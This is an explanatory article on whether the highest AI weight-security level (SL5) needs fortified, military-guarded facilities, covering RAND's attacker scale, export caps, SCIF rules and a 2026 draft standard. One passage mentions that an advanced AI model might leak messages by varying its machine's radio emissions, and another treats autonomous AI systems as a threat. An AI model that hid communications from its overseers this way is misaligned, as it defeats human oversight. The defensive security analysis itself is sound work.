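# Do the highest AI weight-security levels require fortified, military-guarded facilities?

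## What are the security levels and what are they meant to stop?

Security levels are a five-step scale for how well an AI developer protects its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The US research organisation RAND (2024) proposed the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and much of the debate about AI security has since used its terms. The levels run from SL1, which should keep out amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the few operations that the world's most capable states care about most.

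SL5 is meant to stop the world's best intelligence services from stealing a company's best AI model. It may not require all, or any, of the thick walls, remote site and armed soldiers that are commonly thought necessary. Even if it does, a rival state that gave up on stealing the model might still be able to blow up the building. Much of the disagreement about SL5 comes from treating protection against theft and protection against physical attack as the same thing.

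### What a thief gets

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described weights as massive matrices that sit mostly in data centres, though some researchers still kept copies on their laptops. The weights of the leading 2024 models already took up terabytes. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 within a few years.

Most of the money goes into producing the weight file. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating about 750 words with a finished model costs less than half a cent. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs chips to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*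 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about research ideas, explains that a thief can use stolen weights at once without doing any research, whereas a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

The developer also loses control. A company that serves its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and Thiergart pointed out that the new owner can also remove the safety training. No one can recall the copy, either. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

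RAND also chose to focus on weights because they are easier to defend than most of what an AI company knows. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but nobody can memorize terabytes of weights. Few people need to read the whole file, since most work with a model can go through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Walls, locked doors and slow cables can therefore give weights some protection that they can't give ideas.

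### Five attackers, five levels

RAND matched each security level to a class of attacker, which it calls an operational capacity (OC). It defines each class by the people, time, money and existing access behind an operation. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation, and each class can also do everything the classes below it can.

| Level | RAND's definition: a system that ... | Matching attackers | Ceiling on one operation |
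|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | OC1: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones attacking at random | One person with limited professional skill, several days, $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" that are moderate in effort or untargeted | OC2: individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000; personal cyber infrastructure, no existing access |
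| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | OC3: famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major attack infrastructure, no existing access; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | OC4: many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people with mixed skills, including human intelligence and physical operations, a year, $10 million; vast infrastructure and state powers such as legal cover |
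| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the world's leading cyber powers | OC5: the handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, $1 billion; state powers, and access built up over decades |

The same intelligence service can fall under both OC4 and OC5. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. The step from SL4 to SL5 therefore depends less on who the attacker is than on how much they want these particular weights.

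For the first four levels, RAND writes that a system "can likely" stop the attacker. For SL5, it writes only that this "could plausibly be claimed", and only for most operations by the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology omits these qualifications in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes SL5 as security "capable of withstanding" such operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps doing some of SL4.

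The definitions themselves have held up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in July 2026.

### How RAND decided what belongs at each level

RAND gave each level a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that should roughly achieve it, because a company can't work out what to buy from a definition such as "thwarts OC4". The measures involving guards and buildings are in these benchmarks.

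RAND first interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion): six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It drew on these interviews and the published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways to reach the weights or get part of the way there. Four of the nine categories of attack cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks (such as reading a machine's stray radio emissions), physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

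Before listing an attack vector, RAND looked for a real case, or for several experts who could vouch for cases that never became public. It also included a few new kinds of attack, mostly on AI systems themselves, that most of the experts who commented on them thought likely. The seven physical vectors range from leaving infected USB sticks in a car park to an armed break-in and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the site.

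The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- 1: up to a 20% chance of success
- 2: 20–40%
- 3: 40–60%
- 4: 60–80%
- 5: over 80%

The number refers to one operation against one target. RAND told its experts to imagine an average technology company with only everyday protections, plus any specific defence the attack is aimed at. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other attacks are needed to reach them. The estimate also accounts for the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks, so a low score for a violent attack may reflect a state's reluctance as much as its inability.

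A measure against an attack vector first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. In what RAND calls organisational leverage, an attacker gains a hold over the company itself, for instance by investing in it and then pressing for access. The scores from OC1 to OC5 are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5. OC4 attackers are the first with a real chance, so the vetting of investors first appears in the SL4 benchmark. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so RAND first asks for a programme against insider threats at SL3. Eight of the 38 vectors are likely out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which is part of why the top two levels are so much more demanding.

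The method has weaknesses, most of which RAND acknowledged. The scores are rounded impressions of where expert opinion clustered, because many interviewees gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. An attack with a 15% chance of success scores 1, so the rule requires no measure specifically against it. That threshold is lenient if an attacker can try many times. RAND also departed from the rule where experts thought a level needed more layers of defence, and it presented the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not a full standard.

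The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed most about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. RAND's requirements for buildings and guards at its top level are therefore informed judgement on a contested subject, and nobody had tested them against an OC5 attacker.

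### Theft and destruction

Security specialists usually divide protection into three aims: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read or copy the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (its owner can use it when needed). An attacker can defeat one of these without affecting the others. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, noted that an intruder might manipulate weights without taking them, or might copy them and leave the original file unaltered, so that the owner never finds out. A missile strike would stop the owner from using the site but give the attacker no copy of the weights.

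RAND's 2024 analysis covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Most of its discussion of states assumes a foreign intelligence service trying to take the weights unnoticed. It acknowledges that integrity and availability matter but leaves both out of scope, so a data centre that burns down without its weights being stolen has not failed by RAND's standard. At SL5, RAND ranks security well above availability, so staff may not break the security rules to restore a failed system.

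The two aims can also conflict. A spare copy of the weights stored elsewhere would preserve them if a building were lost, but every extra copy is one more thing to steal, and from SL3 upward RAND recommends keeping weights in only a small number of centrally managed places. The spare copy would not replace the lost chips either.

Later work has widened the scope beyond theft. A plan from the RAND team for a national push towards SL5, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage together. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Task Force's first draft of a standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) keep RAND's OC5 attacker but name confidentiality, integrity and availability as joint objectives. They expect rival states to want to obtain the models SL5 protects or to "prevent rivals from doing so", and their construction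 rules for a facility depend on whether its owner fears only theft or sabotage as well.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, a project that loses weeks or months to sabotage might never catch up, so rivals have more to gain from damaging each other. If she is right, sabotage could set a leading developer back decisively even if no files are stolen.

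Even so, "sabotage" in these documents mostly means covert damage rather than bombing. The draft standard's list of attack routes covers insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion, hacking, leaks through a machine's emissions, and inputs crafted to corrupt an AI system, but not missiles or drones. Covert sabotage is deniable damage through hacking, insiders or tampered parts, while a strike is an open physical attack by a state. Many precautions against spies also hinder covert saboteurs, who need the same access, but they do little against a strike, which needs no access. Both kinds of attack matter for MAIM, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by being able to sabotage each other's projects.

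### What "fortified" and "military-guarded" can mean

The belief that SL5 means a fortress under military guard rests on two words that each cover several things.

"Fortified" can refer to three kinds of protection. Intrusion protection uses walls, locks, alarms and guards to keep people and listening devices away from the equipment. Blast protection uses reinforcement, distance or burial to keep a building working after explosives hit it. Active defence uses weapons or jamming to stop missiles, aircraft or drones before they arrive. A site can have any of these without the others. For example, a shielded, windowless room on the fourth floor of an office block might protect equipment well against spies but not against a cruise missile.

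Writers on security do not always distinguish protection against intrusion from protection against blast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for "physically hardened" facilities at their highest level, alongside isolation, shielding against stray emissions and strict access control. "Hardened" there refers to how difficult a place is to enter or listen in on, not to blast resistance.

The term "military-guarded" is just as vague. The guards could be armed private guards employed by the company or a contractor, federal civilians who carry weapons under a government agency's authority, or soldiers under military command. RAND calls for multiple armed guards at SL5 but does not specify who should employ them. At SL3, it accepts the company's own staff or a high-end private security firm.

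The IFP plan goes further, and proposals like it may be one source of the military image. According to the plan, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. It recommends government-owned SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, with the Defense Department involved in physical security. The definition of SL5 requires neither government ownership nor Defense Department involvement. Even with the department involved, the guards might not be soldiers, because it could hire civilians. Soldiers at the gate would add only to intrusion protection. They would count as active defence only if they had air-defence weapons or jammers.

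## What does RAND's highest level ask of a building and its guards?

RAND covers the guards at an SL5 site in one sentence of an appendix, saying that protected areas need "multiple armed guards and digital security systems at all times". RAND doesn't specify how many guards there should be, what training or weapons they need, or how strong an assault they should be able to repel. Its SL5 measures call for a closely watched space that very little data can leave, but they don't include soldiers, blast protection, or an underground or remote site.

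### From a rented data centre to armed guards

Each of RAND's benchmarks includes everything in the ones below it. At SL1, the lowest, a company keeps its weights mainly with an ordinary cloud provider, whose data centres already employ security guards. SL2 makes guards at the data centre a requirement, along with entry only for authorised people and a log of visitors. A company that stores its weights with a standard cloud provider already meets the guard requirement.

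SL3 is the first level that affects the floor plan. Every route from a public area to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Staff must search the premises for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. The landlord's guards no longer meet the requirement for guards, and the company must pay testers to try to get in.

SL4's rules are based on the assumption that some insiders may be working for someone else. Guards and electronic systems watch every route to the weights around the clock, and even two people acting together can't get in without someone else's approval. A paper visitors' book and a digital system both record every entry. Nobody may bring a laptop, phone or USB stick into or near the protected area. The machines can't share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand close to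 a thin wall bordering an untrusted space. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet its SL4 isolation rules, though a more specialised service might.

The area inside this boundary can be small. At SL4, it may be a single machine or a whole data centre, as long as the rules cover every connection to the outside world. At SL5, RAND expected companies to train their models, and do at least part of their research, inside an isolated network. That network would probably fill a large hall or an entire data centre because training takes so many chips (GPT-4 took an estimated several thousand chip-years), but the security rules would be the same for one room.

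SL5 adds armed guards. RAND cites real armed break-ins and military takeovers that help explain why, including masked thieves storming a Chicago data centre, the Myanmar military moving into the country's telecoms companies, and the nuclear plant in Ukraine that the head of the UN's nuclear agency described as out of control in 2022. A few armed guards could deter or delay the thieves, but they couldn't hold off an army, even with SL5's other measures.

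RAND says almost nothing about where the building should be. It warns only that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets within their borders.

### Inspections, removed parts and bodyguards

The remaining physical measures at SL5 mostly address risks from people allowed in the room and from equipment that may have been tampered with. Even the most trusted staff may not work with the system alone. Inspectors frequently check every device in the isolated network, for instance weekly, for drill holes, hidden microphones and swapped cables. Technicians physically remove or disable cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules, antennas and USB ports. Turning these parts off in software is not enough, because an intruder who controls the software could turn them back on.

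Some of the guards would work far from the building. SL5 includes counterintelligence support and physical protection, such as security guards, for senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive material. RAND's experts judged extortion to be as feasible as bribery for every class of attacker. Even a minor criminal can find out where an engineer lives and threaten to stab them, and thicker walls at the data centre would not prevent this.

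RAND's recommendations come closest to military practice in staff vetting. From SL4 upward, people with direct access to the weights go through a programme comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the Defense Department uses to screen people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND's version includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND does not ask for a guard force like a nuclear site's.

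RAND's most demanding rule for the building is that any system that stores or can access the weights needs protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI). Top Secret is the highest standard level of US classification, and SCI is intelligence material with further limits on who may see it. RAND refers companies to the US technical specifications for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building constructed for such material, and advises them to ask the relevant government bodies for the full requirements. At SL4, RAND does not require SCIF-like protection against leaks through a machine's emissions.

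RAND adds that government accreditation is "not necessary". The benchmark requires an equivalent level of protection but doesn't specify who must own the site, so a company could meet it by building to SCIF specifications on its own property, with its own guards. SCIF construction rules mainly address intruders and eavesdroppers, so they don't implicitly require blast protection.

Walls and guards are only part of the defence. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail, and testers attack each one separately. If the guards and locks count as one layer at SL5, a thief who gets past them should still face seven more.

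### How long it would take to leak a model

A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, enough for a complete copy of a large model. RAND therefore limits how much data can leave the protected area, whoever is sending it, and this limit provides much of the protection that people tend to expect from walls.

SL5 allows weights to be stored either on specialised tamper-resistant hardware that runs the model but can't output its weights, or on a completely isolated (air-gapped) network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves this network, including paper documents, and such exports should be rare. The data must be encrypted and carried on storage devices that are easy to destroy, such as optical discs, each too small to hold more than a hundredth of the full weights. In total, no more than 50 gigabytes (GB) may leave in a month. The one exception to these rules is that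 the weights themselves may leave inside the tamper-resistant hardware.

For a model of two terabytes, or 2,000 GB, the cap works out as follows:

2,000 GB ÷ 50 GB a month = 40 months

A thief would also need at least 100 discs, since each could hold at most 20 GB, and would have to get all of them past the reviewers.

SL4 has a different cap. Hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, restricts the combined output of all continuous connections to a small share of the weights each year. RAND suggested 5%, while noting that the figure needed more research:

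5% of 2,000 GB = 100 GB a year

2,000 GB ÷ 100 GB a year = 20 years

SL4's cap is stricter than SL5's for any model smaller than 12 terabytes, but the two caps cover different things. The SL4 cap applies to live connections, where data flows out without anyone looking at each item. The SL5 cap covers everything that leaves by any means, and reviewers examine it first. Because SL5 includes the SL4 controls, a live connection out of the isolated network would still have to stay within 5% a year.

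These times are based on the assumptions that the thief needs the whole file, can't compress it, takes it from a single site and uses the entire allowance for stolen data, and that the cap holds. RAND warned against the first two assumptions. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still perform decently with 4-bit weights, so a thief could take a quarter of the data and get a useful model. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a copy of only some of them might be dangerous. RAND advised companies to treat the effective size of a model as at most a tenth of its actual size, and preferably less.

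| What the thief needs | Amount of data | Time at 50 GB a month (SL5) | Time at 100 GB a year (SL4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 2,000 GB | 40 months | 20 years |
| A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model | 500 GB | 10 months | 5 years |
| A tenth of the file | 200 GB | 4 months | 2 years |

A stolen model would probably be badly out of date after 40 months, but after four it might still be among the best in the world. At SL4, a company can fix this by calculating the 5% from the effective size, which lowers the cap to 10 GB a year and makes the theft take 20 years again. The SL5 cap is a fixed amount, so it doesn't shrink with the model or with better compression. A company would have to lower it to 5 GB a month to make a 200 GB copy take 40 months.

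The 50 GB figure isn't especially strict in other ways either. One of RAND's examples for SL3 allows the same monthly total, with up to 50 researchers each taking out 1 GB. SL5 is much harder to exploit than that arrangement because several people review the exports. To use the whole allowance, a thief would need to disguise the weights as legitimate exports month after month, or recruit the reviewers.

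All of this fails if someone can carry a drive out of the room or hide a transmitter inside a server. The guards, the ban on devices, the supervised access and the weekly inspections are meant to ensure that data can leave only through the approved exits. That takes careful searches and attentive staff more than firepower.

A cap of 100 GB of output a year allows only about three kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of plain English, shared among everyone who uses the model at that site. This would hardly matter in a training centre, where few people outside need live answers, but it would severely restrict a popular public chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. For models that serve the public, RAND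 hoped to rely on the tamper-resistant hardware instead.

### The experts' doubts

RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, but neither extreme of opinion gives a good reason to build a fortress. If the SL3 benchmark already stops everyone, as some thought, a developer needs two locked doors on every route and an hourly patrol, but no armed guards. If no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, as others thought, armed guards won't protect the weights, and there is little reason to think a battalion would, because such an operation has dozens of other ways in, including bribery and compromised suppliers. Heavier guarding would make sense only if states could overcome everything at SL5 except its guards, and RAND doesn't report that any expert believed this.

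The most controversial measures at the top two levels were those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Experts disagreed, for example, about how many people should have access to the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number with access falls much further, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The number also affects physical security, because guards can search 20 people a day far more thoroughly than several hundred.

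Many experts independently raised two technical priorities, and the experts overwhelmingly agreed on both. The first was modern, well-run security infrastructure, which lets a team see and control what happens on its systems. The second was confidential computing, which processes data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner and operating system. The experts agreed more on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which ones mattered most. RAND's work therefore supports including armed guards at SL5, but a company can't use it to work out how much safety they add.

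According to RAND, technical obstacles put SL5 out of reach in 2024. No combination of off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The tamper-resistant hardware for running models didn't exist, and confidential computing on AI chips was immature and offered no protection against physical attacks. SL5 also requires formal verification of critical hardware, a mathematical proof that a component does what its designers intended. By contrast, a company could already have hired armed guards and built a SCIF-like room.

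In its detailed benchmark, RAND wants the national security community to recommend trustworthy software, provide a short list of hardware suppliers, advise on tamper-proof enclosures and explain the full TS/SCI requirements. Companies would also need counterintelligence support for their staff. None of this help involves troops, but governments are the natural source for nearly all of it, and a private company would struggle to replace them.

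By August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) had proposed a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. The design relies on strictly separated systems, links that carry data in only one direction, and formally verified protocols. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues still say only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations.

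### Is Top Secret protection a high enough bar?

TS/SCI is a convenient benchmark because it already exists and companies can ask people who have used it for decades. Its record against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop is mixed. RAND listed several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from within the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen became known as the most damaging spy in the FBI's history. Both already worked for the government, so they didn't have to break into a guarded room.

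Classified systems may have a more basic weakness. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in the US Senate that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. The model was Mythos, which its developer, Anthropic, had released only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities.

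Warner made the remark before the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Security Affairs, in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, mistakenly described it as Senate testimony and placed it in an Intelligence Committee hearing. The Banking Committee's hearing page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a technology trade association, three from policy institutes, and none from the NSA or Cyber Command. Warner was passing on what Rudd had told him while arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before their release.

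Later accounts were more cautious. On 23 June, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The official said the model had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Some social media users had presented the remark as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow, in *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, explained that the remark referred to an exercise in which the agency's own testers reportedly used Mythos to probe its networks. Shashank Joshi, who had helped spread the remark by quoting Warner in *The Economist*, said it would be a mistake to take it literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions",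 and regretted leaving out those caveats.

The accounts agree that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in classified systems during an authorised test. They conflict on whether it broke into nearly all of them, and the only support for that claim is one senator's report of a private conversation. They also don't specify what access the testers started with, which matters because a model that starts with an employee's login on a classified network has a much easier task than one that starts outside it.

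Even the weaker version undermines TS/SCI as a yardstick. If a commercial model can find holes in such systems within hours, a company that merely matches their protection can't assume it would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Equivalence to TS/SCI is only one item in RAND's long list, which also includes the output caps, the isolated network, the eight layers and a dedicated team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities. An isolated store of weights with hardly any connections also gives an attacker much less to target than a network that many people use every day.

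The test is stronger evidence about software than about buildings. Nobody reported that Mythos had defeated a SCIF's walls, shielding or guards. More soldiers or thicker concrete would not fix a software vulnerability, so a developer who took the result seriously would have reason to cut connections, simplify its code and use similar models to find its own flaws before attackers do.

The episode does cast doubt on the attacker scale behind the security levels. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. An AI model that can find in hours the flaws that took specialists weeks gives every class of attacker more capability for the same budget. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the US government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to the Associated Press. If they are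 right, a group with OC4's budget could soon carry out digital attacks that experts in 2024 expected only from OC5, and the software measures at both levels would need to be stricter. The rules for guards would change much less, because someone would still have to carry the drive out of the building.

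## What would a facility built to the 2026 designs look like?

It might look like an ordinary data centre with a good fence from the road. RAND's 2024 benchmarks set a level of protection for the building but don't specify its layout, and two documents from 2026 supply much of that detail. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of an SL5 standard, its first draft, in March, and RAND published a design for data centres that run finished models in August. Nearly all the unusual construction in the SL5 draft is indoors, in sealed rooms that outsiders can't see into or listen in on. The walls of those rooms can be plasterboard.

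### From the fence to the weights

The outermost layers in the draft are meant more to detect intruders than to stop them. They "may include" a perimeter fence, access controls at the building's entrances and controlled areas around the most sensitive rooms, all intended to make detection more likely before an intruder reaches the Red Zone, the SCIF-like enclosure that holds every system able to reach protected information. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to consider these layers when they choose a site and lay out the building, but they don't prescribe a fence's height or its distance from the road.

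Black Zones are areas where no machine has a network path to protected information. They can share a building with Red Zones, so a canteen with ordinary Wi-Fi could be on the other side of a Red Zone wall. Red Zones can also be far apart. The draft lets a company's protected network include remote offices (its example is San Francisco) as long as each one meets all the same rules. Part of an SL5 facility could therefore be a windowless suite in a city office block, hundreds of miles from the chips.

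Anyone entering or leaving a Red Zone passes through a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors. They must prove their identity in more than one way, such as a card and a fingerprint, and sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them. At least two authorised people must be present inside the zone at all times.

Only staff in the highest of the draft's five vetting tiers may be in a Red Zone without an escort. Suppliers' technicians, and even employees in the fourth tier, need someone from the top tier with them throughout the visit. This rule could be hard to follow in practice, because the draft describes the top tier as custodians of the weights but also puts every terminal on the protected network inside a Red Zone. Read literally, the rule would force a company either to put hundreds of researchers through the most intensive vetting and monitoring or to find escorts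 for them.

Nobody may use wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment in a Red Zone. Shielding around the enclosure keeps radio signals in, and dedicated power equipment prevents an eavesdropper from learning about the computation through the power line. Traffic from the Weight Enclave that leaves the Red Zone must run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if encrypted and going only to the next building. The ordinary SCIF rules that the draft borrows from require this only for unencrypted traffic.

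The racks that process the protected models get a second layer of shielding. Each rack must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, letting out no more than one ten-billionth of their power. States can extract sensitive information from such signals, and Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might send messages out by varying its machine's emissions. At 72 chips to a rack, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 shielded racks.

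These racks belong to the Weight Enclave, the part of the network where systems can access the weights directly. Staff train, run, fine-tune and study the model here, using only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody can write code interactively there. The Task Force expects AI models to do much of the research, so it lets them run experiments on confined machines elsewhere in the protected network, where the rules on untested code are looser.

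Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. Under the draft, each company would calculate its own limit from the size of its model, which avoids the weakness of a fixed allowance like RAND's 50 GB a month. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company legitimately needs. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only the plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model do the detailed work outside.

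Incoming data stays in a physically separate staging area while software screens it for content meant to corrupt an AI system and people review what the software flags. According to the draft, nobody yet knows how to reliably detect such content when the attacker is sophisticated.

It also leaves open whether the enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks.

### What the walls are made of

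The rules for SCIFs don't require a fortress, but a popular idea that SCIFs are fortresses may have contributed to the image of SL5 as one. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* proposes "fortress-like data centers" modelled on SCIFs, and says that SCIF buildings typically have thick concrete walls and that some are underground. Some SCIFs may well look like that, but *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), the US Defense Department's guide for its own building projects, describes a much plainer room. Its criteria follow the technical specifications for ICD 705, the intelligence directive on which the SL5 draft also relies.

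A SCIF is secured on all six sides. Its walls run from the structural floor to the underside of the floor or roof above, past any false ceiling, and builders seal the edges. Pipes, ducts and cables must pass through without weakening the barrier. The standard wall is a stud frame with one layer of 16-millimetre plasterboard on the outside and two on the inside. A four-layer version blocks more sound. The site's security manager can choose a reinforced wall or a vault instead, with approval from the official who accredits the room. An existing brick or concrete wall may also be acceptable.

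The draft standard requires a Red Zone to meet either Sound Group 3, where someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it, or Sound Group 4, where even brass instruments are faint or inaudible. According to DoD, this soundproofing is meant to keep people from accidentally overhearing conversations, not to defeat deliberate attempts to record them. The draft bans windows except where a safety code requires them, and those must be shielded and stay shut.

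DoD expects the finished secure area to resist forced entry, secret entry and visual surveillance, and to show visible signs of any break-in that went unnoticed. A builder who wants to exceed the standard because of a security risk needs a waiver, just like one who falls short of it. In a large building, DoD recommends putting the most secure area in the centre, in the basement or on an upper floor. The upper-floor option suggests that the area isn't meant to be a bomb shelter.

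DoD describes the standard wall by its layers and sound rating, but doesn't say how many minutes it should keep out someone with tools. A person with a power saw could probably cut through three sheets of plasterboard well within five minutes, so against a determined break-in, the alarm and the people who answer it matter more than the wall.

The draft therefore requires sensors on every way into a Red Zone and motion detectors inside, and it adopts two response times from ICD 705:

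- 5 minutes for open storage, where sensitive material stays accessible outside locked containers
- 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock the material in government-approved containers before they leave the room empty

The five-minute limit would presumably apply to a data centre, because staff can't lock running servers in safes every evening. To copy a two-terabyte model in that time, a thief would need to move about 6.7 GB a second (2,000 GB ÷ 300 seconds) and then get out past the people arriving. A saboteur could do a lot of damage to the machines in less than five minutes.

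The draft sets this deadline but doesn't specify who should meet it. The responders would have to be on the site or very close to it. That fits RAND's 2024 call for armed guards, but the guards wouldn't have to be soldiers. DoD's own rules don't require a military base either. Under those rules, outer layers of security are desirable for SCIFs in the United States and compulsory abroad. A base or a contractor's compound with a dedicated response force can provide them, but so can a fenced compound with a controlled gate or a ring of alarmed offices around the SCIF.

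### No bombs in the draft

The draft describes doors and shielding in detail but includes no blast protection, air defence or military guard. Its physical controls beyond the ICD 705 rules cover escorts, vestibules and emissions, and it omits RAND's requirement for armed guards. Yet Thiergart and colleagues name availability as one of their objectives, which bombing the data centre would defeat.

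One explanation is that the draft is partial. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Companies can't build a shielded data hall in six months, so the first version concentrates on what they must plan years ahead. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold information classified as Secret.

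This only partly explains the omission, because blast protection also takes years to plan. A company can hire guards in a few months, but it can't easily bury or reinforce a finished data centre. If the Task Force considered blast protection essential to SL5, one would expect a draft about long lead times to include it. Its absence is some evidence that they didn't, though a later version could add it.

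How much of ICD 705 a company applies depends on whether it mainly fears the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research ideas and AI systems that act on their own. The draft doesn't list which rules go with which threat, but some links are easy to guess. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some research ideas can leak through a brief conversation or an observed screen. Two terabytes of weights can't be overheard, so soundproofing and blocked windows matter much more to a company that wants to protect its ideas.

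A company that adds sabotage to its list of threats would adopt more of ICD 705, but its facility still wouldn't be a bunker, because ICD 705 addresses spying and burglary. DoD covers explosions and gunfire in other manuals. Its engineers start with a planning guide to decide which threats a project faces, then turn to specialised volumes on subjects such as direct-fire weapons, vehicle barriers and progressive collapse. All inhabited DoD buildings must also meet minimum standards against terrorist attack. For that reason alone, an SL5 data centre owned by DoD might have some protection against bombs that a private one with identical SCIF walls might lack.

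A saboteur might not need to enter the Red Zone. DoD advises designers to keep utilities and general support spaces outside the secure area, which helps secrecy because fewer repair workers go inside. Some especially important DoD facilities get backup generators, batteries and spare chillers so that they can keep working when a part fails. An AI data centre laid out this way would have much of its power and cooling equipment outside the secure area, and its chips can't run for long without power or cooling.

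Thiergart and colleagues list isolating shared power, cooling and fire suppression between separate Red Zones as an open question. If two zones depend on the same chillers, one act of sabotage can stop both. Attackers may also get in through the components themselves. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which warns of theft and sabotage, recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage operators from buying components from China.

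### Who would check the work?

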